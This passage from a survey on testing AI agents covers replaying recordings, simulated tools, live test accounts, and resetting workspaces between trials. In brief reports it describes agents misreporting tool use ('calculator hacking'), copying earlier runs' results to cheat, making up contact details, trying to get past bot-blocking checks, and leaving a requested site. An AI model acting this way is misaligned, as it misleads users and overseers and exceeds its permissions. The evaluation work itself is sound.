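*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) extends the argument to anything that changes an agent's next action. For instance, a team that rewrites a skill file for its calendar commands can't test the new file by inserting it into old logs. The agent has to run again from the point where the file makes a difference.

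### Testing a fix on a recorded incident

Developers can still use recordings for narrower tests, such as checking whether new code would have stopped a particular harmful action. *Chronicle* returns stored outputs for some steps and runs others for real. Suppose an agent emailed far too many people, and the developers then added a list of permitted recipients to the email tool. *Chronicle* replays the model's recorded decision to send the email but runs the updated tool, which should block it. The recording is valid up to that point because nothing before it has changed.

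Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents, including an email sent to too wide an audience. In all six, the original code failed their tests and the fixed code passed. Both versions failed under a comparison method that also replayed the tool's response, because the fixed code never ran. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together and used simulated models, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would catch faults in practice.

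Each recording also tests only one input. When Chawla and Koul introduced 192 small changes into the fixed tools, their tests caught 51. No test built from these recordings could have detected 110 of the 141 they missed, because the recorded input either never reached the altered code or still produced the same decision. For the email incident, a second recording with a slightly different list of recipients might expose a fault that the first one misses.

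### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A similar approach, which keeps the start of a recording and generates the rest, can estimate how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next response. A language model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or lying about tool results, and the researchers used the rates as forecasts.

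Since only one response is new, the conversation can't drift far from the recording. The situations are also real, so the model showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as in actual use. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. Its forecasts of the exact rates for GPT-5.4 were, on average, no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

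To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had originally had with GPT-5.4 itself. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it continues its own, and p the rate in real use. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / p = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / p]

The left side is the full forecast error. The first factor on the right is the effect of starting from another model's conversations. The second compares the same model in the simulation and in real use, so it mostly reflects differences between the two environments. The factors can cancel out, so the forecast would look perfect if the first were 0.5 and the second 2.

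The environment accounted for the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. But Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the responses, which they have since fixed, rather than unrealistic tools. The result therefore supports testing a model in the same setup users get, but it doesn't measure the harm done by inaccurate tool responses.

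The finding that old conversations cause smaller errors doesn't contradict *The Replay Gap*. Gonuguntla asked whether the rest of an old log still applies after a new model takes over, while Williams and colleagues discarded that part of the log.

### Simulating the tools

A single response from an agent can involve hundreds of tool calls, so generating only one response no longer avoids the problem. The new model may call a tool that the old one didn't, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools. They tested it on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, by the company's own employees, and gave the simulator four aids:

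- The original run. The simulator can repeat a recorded result when the new model makes the same call and adapt it when the call is similar. It can also reproduce a failed connection, which matters because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- The code as it stood at the time, in a container. The simulator can run a command there and return the real output if the command needs no network or other outside data.
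- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which shows what a given tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a second model, the discriminator, a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Each aid they tested helped on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

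A response can be realistic and still wrong. A list of calendar events with the right format and plausible names would pass the discriminator even if it omitted the meeting that the agent had just booked. The discriminator and the simulator also used the same model, GPT-5.4, so they may miss the same flaws. More reassuringly, when GPT-5.4 continued its own runs with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real runs.

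The runs came from the part of the traffic for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, so the results are weaker evidence about runs that depend on data nobody saved.

### What would change for email and calendars

A recording of the original run would also help simulate an inbox, as long as the new agent reads the same messages. It would help less if the new agent ran a different search, because the recording contains only what the first agent saw.

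The container would be the hardest to replace. Developers can restore their code as it was on any date, but mailboxes and calendars rarely keep a complete history. Once someone deletes a message or moves a meeting, the earlier state is usually gone, so the tester would have to save the whole account before each recorded run. Wang and colleagues instead reconstructed the earlier data from the recorded calls to Lark. This works for checking whether a simulator reproduces those calls, but a new agent may look for something that does not appear in them.

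A database of other people's tool responses would show the simulator what Gmail's output looks like. It would also contain their private correspondence, and the simulator might copy a real name or address into someone else's inbox. Examples from test accounts would avoid this risk.

Read-only access to the live account could mislead the simulator, because the account has changed since the recording. If the original agent booked the review at 10:00, the calendar now shows that booking, and the inbox may hold the participants' replies. A new agent that starts from the moment before the booking would find the task already done. Coding tasks have this problem less often, because the container holds the old version of the code.

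Recordings also lack other people's replies to messages that only the new agent sends. If the new agent proposes 11:00 to a colleague, the recorded reply "10:00 works for me" no longer makes sense, and no copy of the mailbox contains the right one. The tester has to write a reply or have a model play the colleague.

For office work, recordings are more useful for building the seed state. The tester loads the saved messages and events into a mock service or a real mail server before the agent starts, and the agent's changes then go into an actual database. If the agent books a meeting for 11:00 and lists the day's events again, the new meeting appears in the list.

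## Live services and test accounts

On a live service, an agent can book a budget review for 11:00 and then find it in the calendar, because the real product stores the booking. But the tester has to prepare a real account, then check it and clean it up after each trial, on a system that another company controls.

### Preparing, checking and resetting an account

The tester first registers an account to use only for testing. The agent reaches it with an access token, a secret string that the service accepts in place of a password. Many services let the account's owner limit what a token allows, for example so that the agent can read calendar events but not change them.

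The account then needs a seed state. The tester can keep a template workspace and duplicate it for each task, so the agent changes only the copy. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts its tasks in Notion, an app for notes and databases, from widely used templates, and its GitHub tasks from repositories with realistic histories. Both services are live, and the agent reaches them through their official APIs.

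A trial of the calendar task could run like this:

1. A setup script creates a new calendar in the test account and adds the stand-up at 09:00.
2. The script reads the calendar back to confirm that it contains the stand-up and nothing else.
3. The agent receives the task and a token, and books the review.
4. A checking script with its own token lists the day's events through the service's API and looks for a review in a free hour.
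5. A clean-up script deletes the calendar.

The second step matters because clean-up can fail. If the previous agent's review is still there, a new agent could pass without doing anything, or book a second review and fail. The checking script needs its own token because the agent's may have expired by the time the script runs.

If the agent invites a colleague, the invitation stays in the colleague's inbox even after the tester deletes the calendar. Every address in the seed state therefore has to belong to the tester. This isn't a complete safeguard, because agents sometimes make up contact details. In one *ClawBench* trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a charity's website a phone number that appeared nowhere in the user's data.

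The scripts that check an agent's work also need testing. For each of Wu and colleagues' 127 tasks, an expert edited the final state by hand before accepting the task, to see whether the script correctly distinguished success from failure. Each task took three to five hours of expert work.

### What can change between two tests

A real product can be hosted on its maker's servers or run in a container on the tester's own machine. The container gives the tester much more control.

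| What can change | Hosted product | Real software in a container |
|---|---|---|
| Program version | Whenever the company updates it | Only when the tester updates it |
| Account contents | Through the agent, leftovers from earlier trials, automatic messages or other people | Through the agent or the tester's scripts |
| Rate limits and login rules | Whenever the company changes them | Only when the tester changes the settings |
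| Outside facts, such as share prices | At any time | At any time, if the software goes online |

Some benchmarks connect to a hosted product through software running in a container. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) runs 36 MCP servers in containers and fixes the exact version of each. These servers only pass calls to services and return the responses, and the services, which include Slack, Notion and Google Workspace, are live. Fixing the server's version keeps the agent's tools the same from one test to the next, but Slack can still change its rate limits or the format of its responses.

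### How Toolathlon combines the two

Li, Zhao and colleagues list 32 MCP servers for Toolathlon. Twenty work with remote services, 11 with local software or files, and one, the terminal, with both. Thirteen of the 20 remote servers only read data, for example from Google Maps, YouTube or Yahoo Finance. Agents can change data through the other seven, which connect to Google Calendar, Google Sheets, Google Forms, Google Cloud, Notion, GitHub and the database service Snowflake.

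Four open-source products run in containers: the mail server Poste.io, the university course platform Canvas, the online shop software WooCommerce, and Kubernetes, which manages groups of servers. The agent's inbox is therefore local, although its calendar is live.

This arrangement protects people outside the test. In one task, the agent reads CVs, fills in a Notion database and emails a rejection to each applicant whose chosen position is closed. The Notion database is live, but the emails go to the local mail server, so no real person receives a rejection. Claude Sonnet 4 completed this task after 45 tool calls.

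The arrangement also separates services that normally work together. An invitation from Google Calendar usually arrives in the guest's inbox, but it would probably never reach a mailbox on a private Poste.io server. Toolathlon can therefore test an agent's use of calendar and email separately, but it can't easily test tasks that depend on the connection between them.

Of the 108 tasks, 72 begin with a prepared state. A script replaces old data with new, a folder supplies the files the agent needs, or both. Each task has its own checking script. One task required the agent to go through every developer's work in a GitHub project and record their tasks in Notion. Claude Sonnet 4 failed it because the script found 91 rows instead of the required 116.

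In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest success rate, 38.6% on a single attempt. It solved 51.9% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, and 20.4% all three times. GPT-5 came second with 30.6%. These models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what agents can do in late 2026. Newer scores may also cover different tasks. EvalScope's *Toolathlon Official Service Wrapper* includes a task list from the official repository called Toolathlon-Verified, and scores on it are comparable with the older ones only if the tasks and checks are the same.

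Toolathlon's live accounts make it hard for others to run. EvalScope's *Toolathlon* guide describes a public service that runs the tests for outsiders, one job at a time. The service limits each IP address to three requests a day once that address's jobs have run for 180 minutes. To avoid the queue, testers have to register the accounts, obtain the tokens and login sessions, and start the local services themselves, because the official container image includes only part of the system. Two groups that report Toolathlon scores may therefore have used different accounts.

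### Grading the answer instead of the account

Bandi and colleagues grade the agent's final answer instead of checking the account, so the agent can reach that answer in any way. A language model compares the answer with a list of facts it should contain, and the agent passes if it earns at least 75% of the available credit.

In one task, the user asks for the abstract of a paper on advertising controls, and the start date and "locality" of the company's own campaign with the highest engagement. The agent has to find the paper in an online archive and the campaign in a Notion database. Three campaigns tie for first place. The grading list has five facts: the paper's title, its abstract, the tie, the three dates and the three localities. An agent that gets four right scores 80%, so it could report the wrong localities and still pass.

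This method suits questions, but it doesn't detect changes to the account. An agent that deleted a page in Notion while looking for the campaign would still get full credit if its answer was right. If the clean-up scripts didn't restore the page, the next agent might fail because of it.

As of May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest pass rate on the 1,000 tasks, 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 78.2%. The order of the top three is uncertain because their margins of error overlap and a model's score shifts by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on which of three language models grades the answers.

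Accounts are also an obstacle to running *MCP-Atlas*, which has 500 public tasks. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) ran the benchmark in its default configuration, with the 20 servers that need neither third-party credentials nor specially prepared data. Those servers fully supported the expected tool calls for only 89 tasks. Skipping the account and data setup therefore leaves less than a fifth of the public tasks, and probably few of those use personal accounts.

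### Errors and limits from the real service

A live service applies its own permission rules, page limits and rate limits, and sometimes fails for no obvious reason. ClawEnvKit simulates such failures at random, while Bandi and colleagues keep whatever the services return, including temporary failures and responses in an unexpected format version.

These errors seem to cause a minority of failures. When a language model sorted about 6,900 failed runs by main cause, 10.3% were failures to recover from a tool error. Many of those errors may have come from the agent's own calls rather than from the service. However, Bandi and colleagues stop each agent after 100 calls, and report that this limit caused a small number of failures, particularly on tasks that required frequent retries. Those failures depend on both the agent's skill and how the service behaved that day.

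Real services can also return far more text than an agent can use. In Toolathlon, about 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, included an output so long that the harness cut it off at 100,000 characters. Most models succeeded less often in these runs. Agents could still search the full output page by page, so this is a difficulty they can overcome with the right tools. A mock that returned only a short sample would have hidden it.

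Wu and colleagues report that agents do better on local services than on remote ones. In September 2025, GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort solved 76.2% of the MCPMark tasks on a local database and 57.5% on local files, compared with 47.8% on GitHub and 42.0% on Notion. They suggest that models are trained on more examples of local software because developers can produce such examples cheaply.

That explanation is plausible, but not all the results fit it. GPT-5 solved 43.0% of the tasks in a local web browser, a smaller share than on GitHub. Each service also has its own tasks, and the Notion tasks may be harder. These results therefore don't show that a live backend lowers scores.

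### Drift, outages and lost access

Drift is a change in a service or its content that affects scores from one test to the next. Bandi and colleagues warn that rate limits, login methods and data formats change without notice, and that a few of their tasks may become impossible or trivially easy. They describe their results as a snapshot from May 2026 and plan to publish new scores when they detect drift. If a model's score rises by three points between May and November, part of the rise may be due to drift.

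Testers can reduce drift by choosing questions with stable answers. Bandi and colleagues told their task writers to ask only for information that would stay valid throughout the test period. Toolathlon instead looks up changing answers, such as train times, during grading. The grading script may break if the railway's website changes its format. If the timetable changes between the agent's reading it and the grading, the agent fails even though its answer was right at the time.

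Outages and expired logins are harder to recognise from a score, because they only make the agent fail more often. Testers could catch many of these problems by running the reference solution before and after each batch of trials. If the reference solution also fails, they should repeat the batch instead of counting the failures against the agent.

*ClawBench* shows how much a service's own defences can affect a score. Its tasks, such as booking an appointment or applying for a job, run on 144 live websites. Each trial starts with an empty browser profile, a made-up user and a disposable email address. In April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 33.3% of the tasks, Qwen 3.5 passed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 passed 6.5%.

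The researchers examined 26 of Sonnet's failures. In eight, a bot-blocking system had stopped the agent, and in five the agent had got stuck logging in or signing up. Agents were easy to detect because they typed with gaps of 3–16 milliseconds between keys, compared with 191–271 for people, and did not move the mouse. The scoring rules count a run as failed if a bot-blocking system stops it. They make no exception for website outages, so those would lower the score too.

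Whether this is fair depends on what the score is used to claim. An agent that can't get past a website's defences can't complete the task for its user. But an agent working in a person's own browser, with existing logins and a normal browsing history, would probably be blocked less often. The 33.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how well Sonnet fills in forms once it has access.

The rules also encourage agents to get past tests meant to keep bots out. Under the grader's instructions, an agent facing a CAPTCHA should try to solve it, although the researchers say nobody should use the benchmark to bypass websites' access controls. On the property site Zillow, GLM-5 encountered a button that visitors must press and hold to prove they are human. It tried to imitate the touch, failed, and moved to a different rental site, even though the user had asked for Zillow. An agent that stopped and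 asked the user to press the button would also have failed the task.

For email and calendars, a ban would be worse than a CAPTCHA. If a provider suspends a test account for unusual activity, the tester has to rebuild the account and its seed state before testing the next model.

### Read-only access

The simplest way to prevent harm on a live account is to let the agent read but not write. The tester then has nothing to clean up, no message reaches a real person, and the agent still has to handle real search results, page limits and login rules.

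Testers have to restrict the access token itself, because removing an agent's tools for making changes isn't enough if it also has a terminal. In Toolathlon, the MCP server for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, is read-only. One task still requires the agent to update dataset pages there, using a token stored in a file and its own commands or code. DeepSeek-V3.1 found the right licence information but failed because it never used the token this way. An agent could use the same method to make changes the tester meant to prevent, if the token permitted them.

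A read-only test can show whether an agent finds the right meeting or summarises a thread correctly, but not whether it would have moved the right meeting, invited the right people or noticed that the change had failed. The tester can grade a plan instead, but an agent may describe a sensible plan and carry it out badly. Read-only access also removes the risk in most safety tests, because an agent that can't delete or send anything has few ways to cause harm, though it can still put private information in its answer.

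### Blocking the last request

*ClawBench* tests more of the task by letting the agent do everything except make the final submission. A person first completes the task in a browser and identifies the web request that would place the order or send the application. The researchers record its URL pattern, HTTP method and required fields. During a trial, software monitors the agent's outgoing requests, then saves the contents of any match and blocks it. Earlier requests, such as those for searches, logins and form pages, reach the real website.

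A language model then grades the run by comparing the record of the agent's actions, and the saved request if there is one, with those of the person. The interception worked in all 153 human runs and didn't block any ordinary page loads.

Agents behave less predictably than the people who recorded the tasks. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the right products in the basket and began to enter the delivery address. The shop's software then sent a preliminary request with an empty address. This request matched the recorded pattern, so the record ends while the agent is still typing.

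The benchmark probably stopped this agent, although the researchers present the run as a case of an agent failing to commit to the last step. A run ends when the software intercepts a request. This one ended after 173 seconds, too early for either the 30-minute limit or the rule that stops an agent after five idle minutes. A pattern that intercepted only requests with a completed address would have let the agent continue.

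The saved requests also support fewer of the scores than the design suggests. Across eight models, the software intercepted a request in 111 of 1,224 runs, but the published success rates imply about 215 passes. The grader therefore had no final request to examine in at least 104 passing runs. In some of these runs, the agent probably stopped where the rules allow, such as at a demand to verify a phone number. In others, the agent may have submitted the task through a request that didn't match the pattern and so reached the real website.

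For these runs, the result depends on how the grading model interprets the record. On Sonnet, its verdicts were close to those of human reviewers: their totals were 51 and 53 passes, with 47 runs in both. On GPT-5.4, the reported 85% agreement is misleading because no run passed both. The grading model passed 10 runs and the reviewers passed 13 different ones, so they disagreed on 23. GPT-5.4's score of 6.5% is low either way, but it isn't evidence that the agent completed the ten tasks the grading model passed.

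The researchers also looked for unintended effects among 177,687 other requests that could have changed something. Most were for advertising, tracking or routine page functions. They inspected the 464 that contained words such as "submit" or "checkout" and found none that completed an irreversible action. The agents still had smaller effects, such as creating real accounts while working on tasks. In a scheduling task, for example, Qwen 3.5 signed up for the polling site Doodle before the software blocked its poll.

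Blocking the last request keeps the agent from seeing the website's response, so the test can't measure how the agent handles a failure. The appointment may no longer be available, or the site may reject the form, and a capable agent would notice and try again. The researchers also had to exclude tasks with several irreversible steps, because blocking one request can't make all of them safe.

Office tasks often involve steps that depend on earlier ones. An agent that reschedules a meeting may create an event, invite the guests, delete the old event and tell the team. If interception software blocked the invitation, the agent couldn't respond to the guests' replies. If it blocked only the final message, the earlier changes would already be real. A test account can run the whole sequence if the tester also controls the guests' accounts, so interception is more useful for single submissions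 to outside organisations, where the tester can't control who receives them.

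## Isolating and resetting copies of the workspace

Testers usually run each task several times, and a meeting that one agent books stays in the calendar for the next agent unless something removes it. Every trial of a task should begin from the same state, and no trial should be able to affect another. Pysklo and colleagues express the identical start as

S₀(r₁) = S₀(r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are any two runs of a task and S₀ is the state at the beginning. To compare models, testers also need the same start for every model.

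Trials that run at the same time can interfere with each other even if they start from identical workspaces. For example, if two agents share a calendar, one could book the free hours that the other needs. Testers therefore give each trial a state copy, which is its own separate instance of the workspace. To reset a mock, they can delete its data and start again, but on a live service they depend on clean-up scripts.

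Changes to the workspace still have to last within a trial. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security benchmark, runs each task in a temporary container. It keeps state between the sessions of a multi-session task and isolates that state from every other task.

### What a missing reset does to a score

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at booking a budget review. The tester runs five trials in a row in one account without resetting it, and the grader checks only whether the calendar contains a suitable review. After the first success, every later trial passes, even if the agent does nothing. Trial k fails only if all k attempts so far have failed, so it passes with probability 1 − 0.5^k.

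A leftover booking can instead make later trials fail. Suppose the day has only one free hour and the grader looks for a review created during the current trial. Once one agent books the hour, no later agent can. Trial k then passes only if all earlier attempts failed and this one succeeds, which has probability 0.5^k.

| Trial | With a reset | Earlier success counts again | Earlier success blocks the task |
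|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| Average | 50% | 81% | 19% |

The error also distorts comparisons between agents. If successes persist, agents with true success rates of 50% and 80% score 81% and 95%, so the 30-point gap shrinks to 14. If successes block later trials, the same agents score 19% and 20%, making them hard to tell apart.

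Successes that persist between trials distort measures of consistency even more, making an unreliable agent look fairly dependable. An agent that succeeds half the time has about a 3% chance of succeeding in all five independent trials. If its successes persist in the account, all five trials pass whenever the first one does, which happens 50% of the time.

Testers who run trials in sequence can check for this problem by comparing the pass rates of first trials, second trials and so on. If the reset works, the rates should differ only by chance.

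Agents can also deliberately use what an earlier run left behind. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research, describes an agent running in Claude Code that found results from previous runs and copied about 6 MB of them into its workspace. The agent had written that it would use a folder "if it exists from the previous run". *ResearchGym* calls this unambiguous cheating, but it was possible only because the runs shared files. In an office task, an agent that finds a finished report in Drive may be unable to tell that another trial produced it.

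### Copying the data or restarting the services

Li and colleagues' ClawsBench can reset a service by restoring the saved copy of its SQLite file. This takes little time or disk space, because the file contains only one service's records. But when a task uses several services, the tester has to restore all their files together. If the tester restored the calendar but not Slack, a Slack channel might still contain an announcement for a meeting that is no longer on the calendar.

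Agent-Diff instead keeps every trial's data on one PostgreSQL database server and gives each trial its own schema, a named group of tables. The software handles a trial in five steps:

1. It creates a new schema with the same table structure as the service's template.
2. It copies the template's records into the new tables.
3. It puts the trial's identifier into the address of each request from the agent, so the replica service reads and writes only that schema.
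4. It copies the tables before and after the agent works, for the grader to compare.
5. It deletes the schema.

Giving each trial its own database schema lets many trials run at once without a separate database server for each. Trials stay separate only if the software chooses the right schema for every request. If the service also caches recent results in memory, deleting the schema won't clear them.

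Starting new service processes for each trial avoids that problem. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a test system with 507 business tasks. For each trial, a program called the Session Proxy starts a new process for each MCP server the task needs, loads the initial records, and passes the agent's calls to those processes. When the conversation ends, the test software collects the changed records through the proxy. The proxy then stops the processes, even if the run failed. The agent never sees the commands for loading, inspecting and closing the session.

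This clears the services' memory as well as their data, but each trial has to start its own processes. Microsoft keeps the number of processes down by putting related tools in one server. The travel tasks, for example, need only one process for bookings, support tickets, customer records and payments. If testers add a server that changes something outside its own process, such as a shared file or a live service, they have to reset that separately, because stopping the process wouldn't undo the change.

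ThinkingBox ran 12 models 20 times on each task, for a total of 121,680 trials. GPT-5.4 had the highest success rate, 65.4% on a single trial. It succeeded at least once on 91.1% of the tasks and all 20 times on 25.3%. The 25.3% figure measures reliability only if no trial benefits from work done in another.

### Copying the whole machine

Besides changing the services' databases, an agent with a shell can write files, install programs or leave a script running. To reset all of this, testers can run each trial in a new container or virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system.

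Copying a whole VM is slow and takes a lot of disk space. *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on a Mac desktop, uses a 52 GB disk image that takes about five minutes to copy for each instance. To avoid this, it uses copy-on-write, in which all the VMs read from one shared image and each stores only the parts of the disk that it changes. Each VM then starts in under 30 seconds and needs about 1 GB of extra disk space, so a hundred would need roughly 150 GB instead of 5.2 TB. Deleting a trial's changes restores the original disk.

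A saved disk doesn't include running programs, so the machine has to start them again. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), a system that turns ordinary software into test environments, restoring a VM's disk and rebooting takes two to five minutes. Restoring a snapshot that also contains the machine's memory takes about three seconds, because the programs resume with their windows already open.

In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) compare several methods, mainly for coding agents. They measured the last two in the table on the same coding tasks and give rough ranges for the others.

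| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Saves files | Saves running programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the folder | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Save a Docker container and restart it | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Firecracker VM snapshot | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | No | Yes |
| E2B sandbox | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Yes | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Yes | Yes |

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. In the coding tasks, an average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the programs' memory. DeltaBox's speed is valuable in training and in search methods that return to an earlier state after almost every action.

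Office benchmarks gain much less from it. If ClawsBench's 7,224 trials ran one after another, a three-second reset would add six hours in total and a five-minute reset about 25 days. Cutting resets from minutes to seconds is therefore worth the effort, but reducing them further to milliseconds saves little when most of the models have up to 15 minutes per task.

Restoring only the files can cause errors as well as delays. Dong and colleagues point out that a program left running still keeps information in memory about files that the reset has removed. A mock calendar that kept a list of events in memory could have the same fault. After the tester restored the database, the service might still show the previous trial's booking, and the agent would see a meeting that the grader couldn't find. The tester can avoid this by restarting the service or by restoring its memory and files together.

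Some systems don't save the state of running programs. *RippleCP* (2026), a study of when coding agents should save their work, archives the workspace files and uses the transcript to reconstruct what the agent had seen. Saving takes 4.4 seconds on average and restoring takes 9.7. The agent can then resume work on the files, but a program that was halfway through a task doesn't resume.

Even a snapshot of the entire machine leaves out whatever runs elsewhere. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) saves browser environments with their memory and closes their network connections when it restores them. It then compares the screen and the grader's result before and after. It warns that passing these checks doesn't prove the two states are identical or will develop the same way, especially if external services are involved. For example, an email the agent sent to a server outside the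 snapshot would still be there after the restore.

The agent's own notes are also part of the state. Personal assistants often save information for later sessions, and a note such as "the correct room is 4B" would help the agent in the next trial even if the tester had fully reset the calendar. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents with long-term memory, starts each experimental condition with an empty memory.

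Trials also need a clear end. Suppose an agent starts a script that sends 50 invitations, then reports that the task is finished while the script is still running. The score depends on how many invitations the script has sent when the software takes the final snapshot. On a shared machine, the script could continue into the next trial. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) reviewed the documentation of several benchmarks and found that some sources don't explain what happens to programs that are still running, and some describe a reset without reporting any check that it restored everything relevant.

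### What a database comparison misses

In November 2026, *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* reported how closely repeated runs in AppWorld matched the originals. The researchers selected all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 by an agent built on GPT-4o. They ran the recorded code again in fresh copies of AppWorld, without the model, so the agent couldn't choose different actions. They compared the printed output, the database changes and the grader's result with the original run, and counted a match only if two repetitions both agreed.

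Some of AppWorld's behaviour depends on random numbers, including the expiry times of login tokens and the codes for resetting passwords. A random-number generator produces a fixed sequence from a starting value called a seed, so a program's behaviour depends on how far along the sequence it is. Under the declared settings, the researchers set the seed once at the start, while under the stricter control they reset the generator before every recorded step.

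| What had to match | Matches out of 71, declared settings | Matches out of 71, generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Output, databases and grader's result | 42 | 68 |
| Databases and grader's result | 66 | 70 |
| Grader's result only | 70 | 70 |

The gap of 26 runs in the first row falls to 4 when the output no longer has to match. Under the declared settings, 25 runs first differed from the original in text about a token's expiry. When the researchers let the recorded code continue, 24 of these runs ended with matching databases and grader results, and the other timed out. In the remaining four mismatches, the output was the same but the phone app's tables contained different records.

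Most of the differences were therefore harmless to a rerun of fixed code, but a live agent might still react to them because it reads the printed text before choosing its next step.

The researchers also looked for hidden state, meaning information that affects later behaviour but doesn't appear in the comparison. They repeated one run, with 65 steps and 20 logins, under each setting. The two resulting copies passed all three checks and contained the same database records. When the researchers sent both copies the same request for a password-reset code, the responses matched, but the copies stored different codes because their generators were at different points. Setting the generators to the same point before the request removed the difference.

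That difference is minor because either code would have worked, but the login tokens in the same run had a larger effect. Under the declared settings, the 20 logins produced 20 different tokens. With the generator reset before each step, they all produced the same token, as in the original run. The researchers then logged out using the latest token and tried to use the first one. In the copy with different tokens, the first still worked and the program could add a playlist, but in the copy with identical tokens, logging out had cancelled the only token, so the service rejected the request. AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens outside the databases, so comparing the databases couldn't reveal the difference.

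The result also shows that resetting the generator at every step can make separate logins return the same token, so it isn't a good general rule. Setting the seed once and starting new service processes for each trial is a more natural way to get an identical start.

The study shows that two copies can have identical database records and respond differently to the same request. It doesn't show that hidden state changes benchmark scores. The grader's result matched in all 70 runs that finished, under both settings. All the runs came from one old version of AppWorld and one model, and the researchers chose the run with 20 logins because it illustrated the mechanism. A smaller test on 12 runs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, another benchmark for tool use, found no differences.

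### When the grader changes the data

Grading can also alter a workspace. In the AppWorld study, saving the database changes after grading instead of before would have reduced full matches under the stricter control from 68 to 58, because the grader had left the software pointing to a different copy of some of the data. The agent's version was still intact.

A similar fault had a much larger effect on scores on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Chen traced it in October 2026, in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. To grade a run, τ-bench first computes a hash of the agent's database, a short code that changes if the data changes. It then resets the database, runs the reference solution in it and computes a second hash to compare with the first, but it never restores the agent's version.

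The first score is unaffected, because the grader computes the agent's hash before the reset. τ-bench's own software uses only this score, so the fault doesn't undermine results such as gpt-4o's 61% on the retail tasks. But Chen's harness graded each run again after the session had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution. The grader was then comparing that solution with itself, so an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

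Chen had used this harness for 4,320 runs on 30 retail tasks. To correct the results, Chen repeated the recorded tool calls on clean databases. All 33,402 tool responses were identical to the originals, which is good evidence that the repeated runs were faithful. The number of runs passing the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

| Agent | Original success rate | Corrected success rate |
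|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

After the correction, DeepSeek dropped from first place to third. Its original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was too small to be meaningful, but it was now clearly behind both of the top Qwen models. The order of those two remains uncertain. The error distorted the comparison because it raised scores unevenly, helping most where agents had failed most often.

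The grader's second side effect is to add the reference solution's actions to the record of what the agent did. Chen cites a user's report that 1,523 of 2,334 airline runs in a public archive contained these extra actions. In 58 of them, the record showed the complete reference solution although the agent had called no tools. A researcher studying those records could easily credit an agent with actions it never took.

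Chen proposes a set of checks for testing the grader itself. Grading should leave the data unchanged, even if the grader crashes partway through. The order in which runs are graded shouldn't affect the results. An agent that does nothing should fail, and the reference solution should pass. When Chen deliberately introduced faults into graders, the full set of checks detected 54 of the 57 that measurably changed the grader's behaviour. Grading the same run twice and comparing only the verdicts detected none of them, so testers also have to compare the data before and after grading.

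A simpler protection is to grade a copy. τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, repeats the agent's actions and the reference solution in separate new environments, so neither can overwrite the other. But this brings back the problems of replay. Chen reports that some tools return different results depending on the time, so a repeated run can diverge from the original.

### Keeping answers and the internet out of reach

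Isolation must also keep the agent away from the test's own files. An agent that reads the expected answer can pass without doing the work. The seed files are nearly as revealing, because they contain the whole inbox in one place and may show which messages the tester planted. An agent that opens them could pass a search task without searching the inbox.

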